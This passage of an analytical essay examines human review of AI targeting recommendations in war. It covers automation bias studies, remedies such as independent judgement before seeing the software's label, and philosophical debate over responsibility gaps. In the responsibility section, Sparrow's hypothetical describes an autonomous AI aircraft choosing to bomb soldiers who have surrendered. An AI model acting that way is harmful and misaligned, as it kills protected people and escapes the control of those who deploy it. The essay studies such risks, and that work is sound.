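Hawley explains why the operators had provided so little control before. Michael Vane, the general who commissioned his project, was worried about their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces that trust to decisions other people had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but operator training did not cover this. The designers expected operators to handle whatever the machine could not, and paid little attention to what those tasks would be or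 whether a person could do them. The army's own board of inquiry criticised its training for "rote drills", and personnel practices tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. This left them less able to make decisions they still had the authority to make.

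Central Command's investigation found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had not been negligent and had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, which mostly concerned the procedures themselves. Hawley's standard for supervision is stricter than compliance with procedures. He requires soldiers to be the ultimate decision-makers, and does not count uncritical acceptance of the machine's recommendation as effective control.

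### Pressure against refusing

The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence, and nothing in the British summary suggests that the rules obliged them to. But to hold fire, they would have had to trust their own doubts over a symbol that showed a missile heading for them, and they could have died if they were wrong. A reviewer in a headquarters rarely faces that danger, but has other reasons to say yes.

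Rank is one thing that can make it hard to refuse an attack. Suppose a captain reviews target nominations for a colonel who has already sent an aircraft towards one of the targets. She thinks the building might be a clinic, but has no proof. The aircraft is running low on fuel, and the colonel asks what the problem is. She hasn't had time to find out whether it is a clinic. That answer sounds weak next to the system's label and confidence score, but if the attack can wait, lack of time to verify the target should stop it.

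Whether reviewers can refuse in practice depends heavily on which decisions they have to justify. In many workflows it would be natural to let a reviewer approve with one click but require a written reason for a rejection. Suppose each reason takes ten minutes to write. At 400 nominations a day, rejecting all 40 wrong ones takes 400 of the cell's 4,800 minutes of reviewing time. At 4,000 nominations, rejecting all 400 wrong ones takes 4,000 minutes. That leaves 12 seconds to read each nomination, which is too little to work out which ones are wrong.

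An army could shift the burden of justification from refusing an attack to approving it. The reviewer would have to write down what she checked before approving an attack, but could reject one by stating that she could not verify it. The law gives some support to this approach, since attackers must verify their targets and are not obliged to attack everything a machine proposes. But a commander could fairly object that enemy shelling may kill his troops while the reviewer waits for a better image. Someone must also be accountable for deaths caused by delay.

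Reviewers tend to be blamed more for wrongly rejecting a target than for wrongly approving one. If a reviewer rejects a strike on a rocket launcher and it fires an hour later, her superiors can see the result and look up her name. If she approves a strike on a house that contained only a family, they may never learn that she was wrong, because the army may count the dead as fighters. Even a reviewer who cares about civilians will approve doubtful targets if she wants to protect her career, and she may not realize that this is why.

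Quotas also push reviewers to approve targets. One of Abraham's sources in the Israeli army described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. No comparable testimony about American reviewers in Iran has become public, and there is no evidence that Central Command set a quota. But the headline figures in its fact sheets were targets struck, ships damaged or destroyed, and combat flights. If commanders judge a targeting cell by how many of its targets are struck, a rejected nomination looks like lost output, even when it has prevented a wrongful attack.

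A person with full authority to refuse can still fail to use it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Nobody had overruled him, and no AI was involved. He was under great pressure, and all the information he had supported the attack.

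Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air and at sea, where he considers the surroundings simpler. The Patriot shootings count against this. Aircraft returning over Kuwait had published routes, speeds and heights to follow, but the sky was still full of friendly jets that a computer could mistake for missiles.

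### When speed is necessary

The strongest case for acting fast comes from defence. Less than 100 hours into the war, Cooper said that Iran had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones (Israel National News, *CENTCOM commander*). A ship or base under such an attack cannot give each missile a 30-minute review. AI may also help to save crews less directly. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, said one AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during the campaign (Seck 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

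This argument justifies short decision windows for weapons that intercept incoming missiles, because the enemy sets the pace and a person who takes too long may lose the people she is protecting. It also has some force for a mobile launcher that is about to fire, but much less for a building, which will usually still be there hours later. An air force may have a sound military reason to hit hundreds of buildings on the first night, before the enemy can disperse. It can still review those buildings in the preceding weeks and use the last hours to check whether anything has changed.

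Even in defence, a decision that has to be fast can be a bad one. The Patriot crew believed they had to fire quickly, and they misidentified the object. Tighter classification criteria and a working connection to headquarters would have improved their decision without giving them more time. A navy that can't give its operators more than ten seconds to decide can still tell them beforehand which friendly aircraft are due, and keep those aircraft away from the area its guns defend.

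Another reply is that automation gives reviewers more time for the cases that need it. Suppose that 300 of the 400 daily nominations are simple, such as tanks in open country with nobody nearby, and take five minutes each. They take up 1,500 of the cell's 4,800 minutes, which leaves 33 minutes for each of the 100 hard cases. That is enough for the proper check, which reviewers could not do if they divided their time equally among all 400. If software also collects the images and maps in advance, they may be able to do even more.

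The same calculation fails at 4,000 nominations, because the simple cases alone would take 15,000 minutes. Automation frees time for judgement only if commanders do not use that time for more targets, which they will often be tempted to do. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, an Indian news article, claims without giving a source that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises did work that had required 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If anything like that is true, an army could keep a few hundred of the remaining 1,980 as reviewers and still cut most of the staff, or it could keep only the 20 and raise the number of strikes.

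Someone also has to sort the simple cases from the hard ones. If the software does the sorting, a site with an outdated record, like the school at Minab, could get five minutes of review when it needed the full half-hour.

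## Whether people correct the machine

A reviewer who has enough time and real authority to refuse may still approve a wrong nomination, because the evidence that misled the software can mislead her too. Of the 400 daily nominations in the invented example, 40 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the wrong nominations let 8 through each day, while reviewers who catch 10% let 36 through.

### What a second check adds

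A second check helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose the software mistakes farmers with long-handled tools for men with rifles, because they look alike in grainy drone footage. A reviewer who watches the same footage will often see a rifle too, however careful she is. If she checks whose field it is with someone who knows the village, she will still make mistakes, but probably not the same ones as the software.

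Researchers call this human-machine diversity. Drawing on a health care case study, Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide the reasons people miss what a computer has missed. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, but these do not address every cause, such as a reviewer having only the grainy footage.

Even a mediocre reviewer is useful if her mistakes differ from the software's. Suppose a reviewer with her own sources is wrong about one target in five, twice as often as the software, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She would reject 80% of the 40 wrong nominations and let 8 through. A reviewer who is as accurate as the software but makes exactly the same mistakes would let all 40 through.

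The less accurate reviewer also rejects 20% of the 360 correct nominations, or 72 a day. Some of the rejected targets may be rocket launchers that fire on the army's own troops the next morning. The table shows how these mistaken rejections vary across four cells, three of which have the same catch rate.

| Wrong nominations rejected | Correct nominations rejected | Wrong but approved | Correct but rejected | Total approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
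|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 8 | 18 | 350 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 50% | 8 | 180 | 188 | 4.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 8 | 288 | 80 | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 36 | 18 | 378 | 9.5% |

The cell in the third row does no better than rejecting nominations at random. It approves few wrong attacks because it approves few attacks, and one in ten of those it approves is still wrong, the same share as with no review. A catch rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of correct nominations the same people reject.

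The catch rate also leaves out targets that the reviewer never sees. A commentary on War on the Rocks describes software that narrows the options before a commander knows there was a choice. It distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software has dropped a safer target from the list, a reviewer can reject the dangerous one but cannot choose the safer one.

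### Missed and mistaken actions

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. A reviewer who approves a wrong nomination makes a commission error.

The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight sessions, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The researchers told the students with the aid that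 it could be wrong, but the gauges and the map never were.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these, compared with 3% for students who watched the gauges without it. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, which the instruments contradicted, and students followed 65% of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Yet students with the aid responded correctly about 89% of the time overall, compared with 84% for students without it, because the aid was usually right. An army that measured only overall accuracy would call such an aid a success and wouldn't notice that its operators had largely stopped catching the aid's mistakes.

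The students guessed on average that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. Those who thought it gave more wrong prompts made fewer errors, but they gave their estimates afterwards, so they may just have noticed the mistakes they caught. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Similarly, a reviewer might know that the software is often wrong and still feel that checking the target is no longer fully her job.

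Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false engine fire warning. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Caution doesn't seem to explain this, because the pilots themselves said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

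Reviewers in a targeting cell might catch more or fewer errors than the students in these cockpits did. The students had perfectly reliable instruments on the same screen as the aid, which reviewers almost never have. But the students also had to steer throughout, while a reviewer can give a nomination her full attention if the queue allows it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites researchers including Mary Cummings, an engineer who has studied decision aids in time-critical military tasks, for the worry that time pressure and complexity make human oversight more formal than meaningful.

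### Cadets, soldiers and the general public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. Each person answered within ten or seven seconds, then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Deference to AI seems to rise with a little familiarity and fall with a lot.

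Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, though, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so switching doesn't always mean being misled. Many participants were also poor at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about who would catch its mistakes.

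In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. A statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and other differences predicted that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. The margins of error do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

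The 8.3% counts only cadets who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the machine, so it doesn't mean that cadets caught about 92% of the wrong advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they were equally accurate in the test before seeing the advice, they rejected about 69% of the wrong advice. The same calculation gives about 34% for the public. Both estimates are probably too high, since the practice rounds were untimed.

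Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, roughly the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, whatever their first answer had been. Many of the cadets counted as averse had therefore probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

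Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the aid had been extensively tested, which the researchers take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The "tested" aid in the experiment was right no more often than the one still in testing, though in a well-run army testing would be a good reason for more trust. A reviewer with the same habit could trust software too much if someone had tested it in the wrong country or had only claimed to test it.

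The cadets' advantage may come from West Point's teaching, as the researchers suggest, from the kind of people who apply there and volunteer for a survey, or from timing, since the public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. Still, the result counts against the assumption that soldiers obey machines because they are used to obeying orders. *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, a commentary from the academy's Modern War Institute, warns of "accept-and-forget thinking" among leaders who receive information fast. That may well happen, but the cadets mostly resisted it with seven or ten seconds per aircraft.

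An Israeli study comes closer to real targeting, with two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially where the expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion.

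This is the best evidence so far that serving personnel do not automatically approve what a targeting system proposes. It fits poorly with the account of 20-second approvals in Gaza, although participants in an experiment have no superior demanding more targets. But aversion alone does not show that people catch mistakes. Personnel who grow reluctant whenever many civilians might die could be rejecting mainly wrong nominations, as in the first row of the table, or right and wrong ones alike, as in the third. If explanations make them accept more nominations of both kinds, the army will attack more real targets and more wrong ones.

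Responses also varied in other military studies. In a pilot study, the Australian Army Research Centre used realistic simulations of moral decisions on the battlefield and found that participants may give an AI tool's data no weight, contrary to what most researchers assume. It then ran a more controlled choice experiment. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Trust affects whether officers will use a system, but an officer who says she distrusts the software may still approve its nominations at the end of a long shift.

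Results from students and the public show what can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong among reviewers. Even a representative group of soldiers would give misleading figures if too much of the machine's advice in the experiment were wrong. Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, which keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

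Better software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes. Suppose an update cuts wrong nominations from 40 a day to 10, but reviewers relax so much that they catch 20% of them instead of 80%. Eight wrong nominations a day would get through, the same number as before the update.

### Whether the pair does better than the machine

Even if people catch some errors, they may introduce others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks in fields such as medicine and detecting fake reviews. In each experiment, researchers measured how the person performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together.

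On average, a person working with an AI did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. When people were better at the task than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (by 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (by 0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as a reviewer does.

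Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which gave people AI advice that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. If so, a reviewer who is better than the software at recognising a headquarters will make good use of its nominations, while one who is worse may make the results less accurate.

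This is a problem for anyone who defends human review on the grounds that two heads are better than one. But most of these experiments scored overall performance, which treats every error alike, and a targeting cell has to distinguish wrongful attacks from missed targets. The reviewer who is wrong about one target in five doubles the army's mistakes from 40 a day to 80. However, all 40 of the original mistakes were wrongful attacks, and with her review only 8 are, while the other 72 are missed targets. Whether preventing 32 wrongful attacks is worth missing 72 targets depends on what the targets are, and a commander under rocket fire may reasonably answer differently from one bombing empty barracks.

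In the same analysis, neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Results varied widely between experiments, so explanations may help in some settings, but an army should not assume that displaying more information about the AI's output will improve human review. Vaccaro and colleagues think dividing the work may be more promising. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. In a targeting cell, software might search the footage for vehicles while a person finds out who lives next to them, instead of both deciding whether to strike.

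### Training and warnings

Telling people to check is the easiest remedy, but it does not seem to work. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task, either alone or in pairs. One group was told they could verify the aid's prompts, and another that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it produces and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every prompt.

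Neither the on-screen reminder nor the order to verify had any effect. Only the students who had learned about the errors did better. They followed 2.59 of the six wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could check. The training did not help with events that the aid failed to announce. If reviewers behaved like these students, such training would cut the number of wrong nominations that get through from about 26 to 17 out of 40.

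A rule such as "personnel must verify all AI outputs" would probably achieve little by itself. Training should cover the particular mistakes a system makes, which Patriot crews had not learned before they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A reviewer who has seen ten examples of the software mistaking a water tanker for a fuel truck knows what to look for. Reviewers will need new examples after each update, because the software's mistakes may change.

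### Judging before seeing the answer

In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, and people then switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice fairly rarely. Skitka's students, who did not have to answer first, followed most of the wrong prompts. Neither team tested the effect of answering first, and the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Requiring people to commit to an answer first makes them do this, while a reminder on the screen does not.

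A targeting cell could hide the software's label and confidence score until the reviewer had looked at the images and reports and recorded what she thought the building was. If her answer differed from the software's, she would have to investigate before anyone could approve the attack. She could also use these disagreements to see which nominations need most of her time.

The method has limits. The reviewer knows that the software nominated the building on her screen, unless the queue also includes sites it did not nominate. If the software chose the images, it has influenced her answer before she gives it. She might also cling to a wrong first answer and reject a good nomination. The extra step takes time, so it would fail in a cell with 72 seconds per nomination. Where reviewers have half an hour, the method looks like the most promising of the remedies because it helps make their mistakes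 different from the machine's.

### Written reasons

Requiring reviewers to justify each approval may not make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a similar idea by making some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this did not significantly change how well they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so an army cannot assume that telling careless reviewers to feel responsible would have the same effect.

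The same study found that when pilots described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs they had expected but that had not been there. In the same way, a reviewer might sincerely write that she saw guards at the door because headquarters usually have guards. A form that requires her to attach the dated image showing the guards would be harder to fill in from imagination than one that requires only a sentence. It might also send her back to the footage while the strike can still be stopped.

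### A second reviewer

Adding another person improves safety less than one might expect. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, even though both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. People often make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people detecting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A reviewer may hurry if she knows that a colleague will look at the nomination next, and the colleague may trust her review.

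The students in each pair watched the same display, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, so the experiment did not test two people working separately. This matters because a second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. Suppose an attack needs approval from two reviewers, and each catches half of the 40 wrong nominations. If both miss the same 20, all 20 get through, but if their misses are unrelated, only about 10 do.

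To get closer to the better result, an army should keep the second reviewer from seeing the first one's decision and give her different evidence, perhaps intercepted calls instead of drone footage. That would double the work and lead reviewers to reject more genuine targets. If each reviewer rejects 10% of the correct nominations, the cell loses 36 of them with one reviewer and about 68 with two whose mistakes are unrelated. An army with few analysts might reserve the second review for houses and other places where civilians are likely to be.

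### Practice without the system

All these remedies assume that reviewers can judge a target without the software. That ability can fade, as some of the Patriot control officers' skills did. Aviation Today argued that pilots who regularly switch off the computer to practise flying by hand are probably also better at monitoring it when it is on. The magazine based this on common sense, not a study, but it is plausible for targeting too. A reviewer who has never worked out from raw reports what a building is used for cannot form her own answer before seeing the software's.

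An army could have its reviewers work one shift in ten without the software's target nominations. They would find fewer targets on those shifts, which a commander would resent in wartime, so most of the practice would have to take place in exercises or quiet periods. It would also prepare reviewers to work if an enemy cuts off the system. The need for practice will grow as older reviewers retire, because their successors will not have learned targeting before the software arrived and will have to learn it from the beginning.

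### When the person is wrong and the machine is right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and wrongly judged that an Iranian fighter was attacking them. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending, while the ship's data showed it climbing.

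The case supports an uncomfortable objection to human judgement requirements, that people may make more mistakes than good machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until the target is certain, and it will not act out of revenge for dead friends. Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, some of whom panic or commit crimes. If he is right, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

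The Vincennes case shows that people should not be able to attack when a reliable system contradicts their reading of the situation, though not that machines should decide alone. If the crew had been allowed to fire only when the system also indicated an enemy, they would not have shot down the airliner. The rule would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down, because both the computer and the crew were wrong. A navy would also need exceptions to the rule, because otherwise a ship might be unable to fire at an attacker that its computer had mistaken for an airliner.

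A reviewer who can only approve or reject the software's nominations cannot start a mistaken attack herself, the way the crew of the USS Vincennes did. She can mistakenly approve a wrongful attack, which would have happened without her anyway, or stop a legitimate one. So even if she errs more often than the software, she can reduce wrongful attacks as long as she catches some of its mistakes. Arkin's argument applies more strongly to soldiers who choose their own targets, because their mistakes can start an attack.

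People and software probably make some different mistakes. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, describes a child crouching at the roadside who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers read such a scene from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He overstates his case when he says that machines structurally cannot replace this kind of judgement, because he offers no test that would show it. But he can defend human review without that claim, as long as frightened soldiers and image classifiers misjudge different children.

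Some people would want a human to decide even if the machine made fewer mistakes of every kind, because they believe a machine should never decide to kill a person. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of six military uses of AI. Support was higher for AI that helps people decide on lethal force. These results show that the view is widespread, but they don't establish that it is correct.

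Those who defend human judgement on principle have to accept that, if machines alone really did kill fewer civilians, some people would die so that a human could make the decision. Someone who accepts those deaths can hardly be satisfied with a reviewer who approves everything, because then the software decides who dies and civilians get neither the machine's lower error rate nor a person's judgement.

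## Whether anyone is morally responsible

Many people want a human to decide on each attack so that someone answers for the deaths. A rule that a person must approve every attack creates a record of who approved it, but approving an attack does not by itself make a person deserve blame for it. Some philosophers argue that certain attacks would leave a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

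People are usually held morally responsible only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. A driver who hits a cyclist because someone has tampered with her brakes had no control over the car. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have found out. If a reviewer approves a strike on a clinic because she never opened the file that identified it, she deserves blame for not knowing what she was attacking. Whether a court could convict her is a separate question, since the law has its own rules on criminal intent, command responsibility and the liability of states.

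### Machines that learn in use

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, because she knows from the manual what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

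Matthias argues that this division breaks down for machines that learn:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour unless they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
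3. For some of its behaviour, therefore, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The makers could not have removed such errors in advance, because the system needs to make them to learn.

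The second premise is strongest for machines that learn while they operate. An army can avoid part of the problem by freezing its software before release and testing every update. Matthias would reply that even a finished neural network stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read, so its makers can only infer its behaviour from tests. But tests yield error rates, which he dismisses too quickly. He says in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, can't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible.

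People are often held responsible for outcomes they could not predict. A man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger does not know whether the gun will go off. Nobody would excuse him on the grounds that the chance was only one in six. His responsibility depends on whether he knew the odds and had a good enough reason to take the risk.

Matthias also doubts that human supervision can close the gap. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist, and remarks that if an expert could check every such machine, nobody would need the machine. Armies likewise buy targeting software partly because they are short of analysts. But checking a target usually takes less work than finding it, so the eight reviewers in the invented cell can properly check 160 nominations a day. At 4,000 nominations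 a day, they can properly check only 4%, so Matthias's point applies to them almost exactly.

### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war and added the moral premise that, in a just war, someone must be able to take responsibility for each death. He argued that an army that cannot meet this condition treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

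Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. Nothing has malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. The more the machine learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work, and blaming them would eventually be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

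Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons but argues that a machine that really chose its own targets would be different. The officer's orders would influence its choice without determining it, so he would be held responsible for a decision he had not made.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but this would punish the robot only if it suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. A robot capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a moral person in danger. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez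 and Castro, 2026) quotes an IBM training manual's similar conclusion that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their officers' control but too immature to be responsible themselves. He concludes that the army wrongs the people it kills if nobody is held responsible for the machine's decisions, but that holding the officer responsible would wrong the officer.

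Sparrow says that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a time, but he expects the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to push armies into dropping the requirement. He also sees a version of the problem when a person makes the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may have to rely on icons that an AI uses to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the resulting death.

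The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 relied on a false symbol. People had chosen the overly broad criteria that produced it, and others had trained the crew to trust it. A false symbol leaves nobody responsible only if everyone who helped to produce it acted reasonably.

### Accepting a known risk

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony is undoubtedly responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, an adult who lets a learner driver drive alone is negligent. People who entrust a dangerous task to someone not fully competent are responsible for the results. On this view, the senior officers and politicians who send a nearly autonomous machine into battle are responsible for its unjust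 killings.

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the same step in the argument. He says it wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander can decide whether to launch a munition even if she cannot choose which house it hits.

This reply works well when the commander knows the risk. If she knows that 40 of the 400 daily nominations are wrong and orders strikes on all 400 without review, she is responsible for 40 wrongful attacks, even though she could not have identified any of them in advance. Suppose instead that careful tests had put the error rate at 1%, but the town differed from the test site in a way nobody had reason to expect. Then she did not accept the higher risk that the strikes actually carried, and perhaps nobody else did either.

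That looks like a real gap in responsibility, but it also looks like an ordinary accident, which Sparrow grants is common in war. He objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person. Whether his objection applies therefore depends largely on how often commanders cannot know the risk. An army can make such cases rarer by testing the software in the places where it will use it.

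Even a commander who accepts a known risk may not be responsible for everything Sparrow wants someone to answer for. Suppose she launches the aircraft in his example knowing that there is one chance in 1,000 that it will bomb soldiers who have surrendered. She may have been reckless, but she did not decide to kill them, whereas a human pilot who bombed them would have. If the aircraft bombs them, someone may answer for taking the risk, but nobody answers for the decision to kill. Simpson and Müller can say that this is enough, because the person who took the risk can explain and defend it, though the grieving relatives Sparrow describes might not agree.

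### Errors within an accepted standard

Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in blame. They give the example of a bridge that collapses after heavy rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years. If the engineers built the bridge to a reasonable standard, nobody is at fault, because a stronger bridge would have taken resources better used elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

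For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its standard. Suppose regulators allow an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in one patient out of 1,000. If a patient named Andy hallucinates, only the figures for all patients can show whether the drug is acceptable. The manufacturer is responsible for what happened to Andy, since it knowingly sells a drug that can do this. But if the drug meets a properly set standard, the manufacturer is not to blame.

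An army that attacks 350 targets a day and allows one error in every 100 attacks should expect three or four wrongful attacks daily. By this reasoning, nobody would be to blame for them as long as the standard was justified. It may not be justified, because the family next to a target has not agreed to the risk and usually gains nothing from it, whereas Andy took the drug to protect himself from malaria.

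For this reason, Simpson and Müller argue that the decisive question is whether risk is distributed fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could meet that standard. They also want governments to regulate how companies design and build these weapons. An army that set its own tolerance level would be tempted to set it low, because a lax standard can protect its soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians.

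A simpler reply to Sparrow is that a responsibility gap is tolerable if fewer people die. Simpson and Müller attribute this view to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and someone would answer for each death, while machines would wrongly kill 40 and nobody would answer for those deaths. Using soldiers so that someone can be held responsible would be hard to justify to the 60 additional civilians they would kill.

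Sparrow's strongest answer is that the lower number might not last. If nobody can be responsible for a wrongful attack, prosecutors have no one to charge, and an army has one less reason to prevent the next one. This prediction might be wrong for an army that cares about accuracy for military reasons.

### Sharing responsibility across an organisation

Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility separately. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves the problem by distributing responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does among the people who created it and the civilian and military superiors who control its use.

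The strike on the school at Minab shows why this is attractive. According to the published accounts, analysts, planners and commanders all missed chances to prevent it, and no single person's conduct explains it. Looking for one guilty officer would therefore miss most of what went wrong.

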